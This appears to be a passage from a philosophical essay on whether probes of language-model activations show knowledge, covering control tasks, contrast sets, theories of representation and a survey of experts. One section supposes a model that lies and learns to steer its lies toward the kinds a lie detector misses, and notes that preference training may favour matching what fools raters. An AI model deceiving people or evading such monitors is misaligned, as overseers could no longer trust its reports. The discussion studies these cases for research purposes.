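A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved its score largely by memorising which words are usually nouns.

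*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task its label never varies, so memorising is the best strategy. Hewitt and Liang's measure can also conflict with other evidence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on the control task. By their measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

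In tests of truth, holding back whole cities from training already prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising them. A control task is more useful when the same cities appear in training and testing. But it cannot reveal a confound, because a probe that detects likelihood instead of truth would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, and so would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that a network encodes the target property.

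### Reporting one knowledge claim

Someone who says that a network knows something can state which alternatives the claim covers. For Servedio and colleagues' result on cities, such a report might look like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Activations at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B distinguish a city's country from other countries. |
| Positives | True statements such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" |
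| Random negatives | The country comes from a random row of the table. Accuracy: 0.92 |
| Plausible negatives | The model finds the false statement about as likely as the true one. Accuracy: 0.89 on 674 statements |
| Worst result | 0.89, on the plausible negatives |
| Confounds separated | Wording specific to cities, because the training statements were about other topics; likelihood, because the plausible negatives match it |
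| Not tested | Neighbouring countries as a separate group, negated statements, invented cities, instructions to answer wrongly |
| Intended use | Checking other people's statements about where cities are |

The worst result covers only the kinds of false statement tested, and a test with neighbouring countries might lower it. Each accuracy combines true and false statements, so a fuller report would also give the share of each kind of false statement that the probe accepted.

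The last row determines which of the others matter. Suppose that one developer wants to catch wrong answers from a trivia assistant, and another wants to catch a model that lies. For a question about the capital of Australia, they need different labels:

| The model believes | The model says | Trivia assistant | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Accept | Accept |
| Canberra | Sydney | Flag | Flag |
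| Sydney | Sydney | Flag | Accept |
| Sydney | Canberra | Accept | Flag |

In the third row the model makes an honest mistake, and in the fourth it tries to mislead but happens to say something true. The same probe cannot be right for both developers in these two rows. The trivia developer needs the model's own mistakes as negatives, while the lie-detector developer needs honest mistakes among the positives.

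They also need to combine the results differently. Suppose nine-tenths of errors are of common kinds, and a detector catches 95% of those and 40% of the rest. It catches 89.5% overall, which may be good enough for trivia if users' questions produce errors in those proportions. But if training rewards a model for lies that go undetected, its lies may shift towards the kind the detector misses more often, in which case the relevant figure is 40%.

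The city report supports neither use. It includes no case in which the model said something it believed to be false. And at the same layer, Servedio and colleagues' retrained probe did little better than chance on the model's own answers to trivia questions.

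## Does the knowledge depend on the alternatives, or only the evidence for it?

Suppose a network gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Belgium" the same score, and "Paris is in Japan" a much lower one. Researchers try better probes, more data and direct questions, and the result stays the same. Four people could accept all these measurements and still disagree about whether the network knows that Paris is in France.

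A contrastivist would say that the question "Does the network know that Paris is in France?" is incomplete. On this view, the network knows that Paris is in France rather than Japan, but not that it is in France rather than Belgium, and once we have tested the other countries in the same way, there is nothing more to find out. Schaffer and Morton wrote about people and animals, so applying their view to networks extends it.

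A contextualist would say that whether a knowledge claim is true depends on what the speaker needs the network for. "The network knows that Paris is in France" may be true when the speaker wants to sort news stories by continent and false when she wants to address parcels, because the possibility that Paris is in Belgium matters only for the parcels.

Someone who thinks of knowledge as a two-place relation would say that the network either knows that Paris is in France or doesn't, regardless of what anyone wants to use it for. On this view, the network doesn't know, because it has learned at most that Paris is somewhere in western Europe. The test against Japan was too weak to reveal this.

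A sceptic would say that none of this bears on knowledge. The measurements show that the activations contain information about Paris, but many things contain information without knowing anything.

### Changing the thermometer

The obvious objection to contrastivism is that changing the false statements should not change what a network knows, just as changing a thermometer does not change the temperature of a room. Different false statements can change a probe's direction without changing the network.

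A contrastivist can accept this. On her view, the network could tell France from Japan, but not from Belgium, before anyone tested it. Swapping Japan for Belgium only changes which of these facts the researcher measures, just as measuring from London instead of Lyon changes the distance to Paris without moving Paris. The objection would refute the view that a test creates the knowledge it measures, but contrastivists don't hold that view.

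The thermometer comparison still helps to show where the two sides disagree. If two thermometers in a room give different readings, at least one is wrong, because both measure the same temperature, and better thermometers should agree. Some differences between probes disappear in the same way. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on Bob's prompts recovered almost everything that the others had missed, so the other probes were at fault. In the Paris example, better tests do not remove the difference. The network can reliably draw one distinction but not the other, and it is hard to see what further fact both tests could be measuring, one well and the other badly.

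Defenders of two-place knowledge can answer as Baumann did about Sue and the dachshund, by pointing to a further fact that the network knows, which is that Paris is in France or Belgium. They can always construct such a fact by joining the truth with "or" to every alternative that the network can't exclude. This explains why the network passes one test and fails the other, without adding a third place to the knowledge relation.

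The construction works less well when evidence comes in degrees. In the earlier example, there are 20 alternatives, each a twentieth as probable as the truth. The truth has a probability of 50% and each alternative 2.5%, so a claim that reaches 95% has to include the truth and any 18 of the 20 alternatives. "It is one of these 19" leaves out the network's ability to prefer the truth to any single alternative. If such a network only favours the right answer and doesn't know it, then K and AUROC, which count how often the truth scores higher, don't measure knowledge.

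The two-place view also needs a rule for which alternatives a network must exclude. If it had to exclude all of them, it would know nothing, since it can't exclude the possibility that someone forged its training text. Goldman's barn example suggests a rule that doesn't depend on the speaker, which is that an alternative counts if it is a real possibility in the subject's environment. For a network, the alternatives that count might be the mistakes it is liable to make on the inputs it receives. If it sometimes places Paris in Belgium, then Belgium counts, and a test that omits Belgium is weak regardless of which alternatives the tester had in mind.

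I find no stronger version of the two-place view than this one, but it has a cost.

The same network could know where Paris is in a product whose users ask plain questions, but not in one whose users keep suggesting that Paris is in Belgium, just as Henry's knowledge depends on whether there are facades in the district. "It either knows or it doesn't" would then be true only of a network in a particular setting. This view would still differ from contextualism on whether the setting or the speaker determines which alternatives matter.

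Sometimes there is also no good weaker proposition that we can say the animal or network knows instead. If we say that Reilu, the sniffer dog, knows the suitcase contains one of the two drugs she confuses, we credit her with an idea of both drugs, but perhaps her state stands for a smell instead. A network may likewise confuse France with an odd assortment of countries that no ordinary word covers. We then have to ask what its state stands for before we can say what it knows.

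### Flies, bees and small dark things

Theories of representation face the same difficulty, called the disjunction problem. In Millière and Buckner's version, flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, a network that confuses France with Belgium would correctly represent "France or Belgium", and its confusions would never be errors.

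Goldstein and Levinstein describe two well-known replies in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Dretske holds that a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state, and that the state represents the information it carried at the end of the subject's learning period. A bee that turns up after that period can therefore cause an error. A network's learning period is presumably its training, so what its states represent would depend on which alternatives came up in the training text.

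Jerry Fodor instead judged what a thought is about by asking which connection depends on the other. Painted mules make people think of zebras only because real zebras do, but zebras would still do so if nobody had ever painted a mule, so the thought is about zebras. This rule doesn't help with Paris, because if the network has learned only that Paris goes with western Europe, its responses to France and Belgium both come from that link and neither depends on the other.

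Most naturalistic theories now appeal to function, according to Millière and Buckner. On these theories, a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to respond to, and it misrepresents when something else triggers it. But function does not always determine what a state represents either. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander takes a similar state in toads to represent small, dark, moving objects, although it spread because it helped toads catch flies. Someone who starts from what the state is for, rather than what triggers it, could equally say that it represents flies or food. In a pond where nearly everything small, dark and moving is edible, selection would have favoured the same state whichever description is right.

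Training leaves a similar gap between truth and common opinion. A state that tracks common opinion improves text prediction as much as one that tracks truth where the two agree, and more where they disagree. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can give states the function of representing the world, because it rewards factual accuracy. But raters can reward only what they believe is accurate, so on questions that fool them, this training would favour a human simulator over a direct translator, as in the story of the diamond.

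How a system uses an internal state can sometimes determine which of several contents the state represents when its function does not. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, holds that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available where the map was printed. Under these conditions, the map represents only the streets, because its owner does nothing related to the ink.

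Shea, another philosopher, also requires that a system exploit a state's relation to the world for some task. Yetman disagrees with Shea that representation has to explain success. Someone who always holds a map upside down still has a map, even though they get lost as reliably as others find their way.

Suppose the network uses its internal state about Paris to answer a question about the currency used there. France and Belgium both use the euro, so this use can't show which of the two countries the internal state represents. A question about whether the country has a president or a king could show this, because France has a president and Belgium has a king. The way a network uses an internal state can distinguish two possible contents only if the network performs a task where the difference matters, so a researcher has to choose the tasks as carefully as the false statements.

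*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a case where tests of discrimination and use support the same conclusion. Researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. The direction might have represented bridges or famous landmarks, so they checked what else activated it, and only the Golden Gate Bridge did so at full strength. When they set the direction's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A direction for landmarks in general should have made the model mention other landmarks too.

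Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, allows that if researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent. We can still give a contrastive description, such as that the frog's state separates flies from leaves but not from bees. But this description leaves open whether snapping at a bee is a mistake, and an account of knowledge has to distinguish getting something right from getting it wrong.

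### What knowledge needs besides discrimination

A thermometer separates 20 degrees from 25 very reliably, and nobody thinks that it knows the temperature. Even a rock carries information about its past. *Is there a future for AI without representation?*

A 2025 paper considers the reply that the thermometer, unlike the rock, has the function of representing temperature. But having that function does not make the thermometer a knower either. The sceptic can add that a probe may work out the board itself. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that has learned the rules of Othello in its own training, reads the list of moves from the network's activations, and works out a board that the network never represented. The activations would then carry information about the board without being meant to represent it, a distinction drawn in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*

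Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information in its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. The information criterion already needs a contrast set. If Z is the country a city is in and h is the activation, then

information = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the country, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains when one has the activation. Neither term has a value until someone lists the possible countries and says how common each is. The table gives the results for activations that perfectly separate Japanese cities from European ones but do not separate French cities from Belgian ones.

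| Countries in the test, all equally common | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| France and Belgium | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| France, Belgium and Japan | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

So the sceptic, who says that probes find only information, has to name the alternatives too.

To test whether a model uses its information about a property, Harding would remove that information, keep the information about other properties, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. A change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would not be evidence that it was, because the model would still prefer the singular.

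One can test for error by correcting the information and checking whether the output improves. A model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" because it misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation towards "noun" should make the model accept the sentence.

Both tests compare particular labels, and both require a list of other properties to hold fixed. Nobody can train a probe for every property, so Harding lets the list depend on which explanations researchers want to evaluate. Harding also makes representation relative to a task and lets the amount of evidence required depend on the researchers' interests. A contextualist would agree with much of this.

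Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for a state that resembles belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs and people know the answers.
- **Coherence.** It gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
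- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to decide what to output.

Testing accuracy requires false statements as well as true ones, so it raises all the same problems about how to choose them. Testing coherence requires only logical relations between statements, so we can test it for "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" without knowing the answer. But common opinion can also be coherent, as with contrast-consistent search, so telling it apart from truth still requires statements on which the two differ.

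Their example of use already includes alternatives. A model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone who wants to stay dry in the rain. If researchers shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that belief. If it recommends the apple, the shift would look more like it had damaged the model.

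Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and say that what counts as high uniformity depends on the available techniques. If researchers learned where to look for each kind of belief, a scattered set of states could come to meet the requirement. The same network would then count as having something closer to belief because the instrument had improved. It would be absurd for a better thermometer to change the temperature of what it measures, but this dependence on the instrument makes sense for belief if part of the point of attributing beliefs is to help people interpret a system.

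Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, offers an account that suits the two-place view better. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally to two rules, one based on ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) and one based on pupils (slitted for cats, round for dogs). A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish between the rules, but would still only tell us about the network's behaviour. Following the philosopher Martin Davies, Budding says that a network has tacit knowledge of a fact only if a common internal cause produces all its responses about that fact. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would not have this tacit knowledge, even if it gave the same answers.

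Such a cause exists or doesn't regardless of what the tester has in mind, but finding it takes comparisons. Budding relies on experiments by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights to change single facts, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The changes mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts alone. How much this shows depends on which other facts were tested. If the edit had altered a store of information about Paris landmarks in general, the model would still have placed the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, but it might have placed the Louvre in Rome too. Budding also notes that later researchers could edit facts about equally well at other places in the network, so the experiments may not have found where the model stores them. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

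People in different fields also count different things as knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people, including about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, on five definitions of knowledge from epistemology.

| A subject knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| p is true and the subject believes it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
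| p is true and the subject believes it with justification | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| p is among the things it knows, with no further analysis | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| it reaches p through intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| it believes p, and this helps it to make correct predictions | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

None of these definitions mentions alternatives, but when Fierro and colleagues apply them to language models, they define belief as high confidence in p relative to the other values p could take. They explain that the probability of p alone isn't enough because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. Every definition in the table except the unanalysed one includes belief, so testing the other four requires a contrast set. The justification requirement can be tested without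 rival answers, by looking for a training text that states p or checking the model's reasoning for it.

Fierro and colleagues' stricter version of true belief also requires a model to believe whatever follows from p and nothing that conflicts with it. Llama 3 8B answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs, so by this definition it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. That seems harsh, because "no" is a reasonable answer to "Do mammals lay eggs?" if the question is about mammals in general. The answers conflict only if "no" means that no mammal ever lays eggs. The definition based on predictions allows such exceptions, and under it Fierro and colleagues count the model as knowing.

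Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models know something now and 54% said they do not. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups thought that models could know something in principle (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). The groups were so small that a handful of different answers would move the figures by about ten points, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. The survey included no question about whether knowledge might depend on the alternatives a model has to distinguish from the truth.
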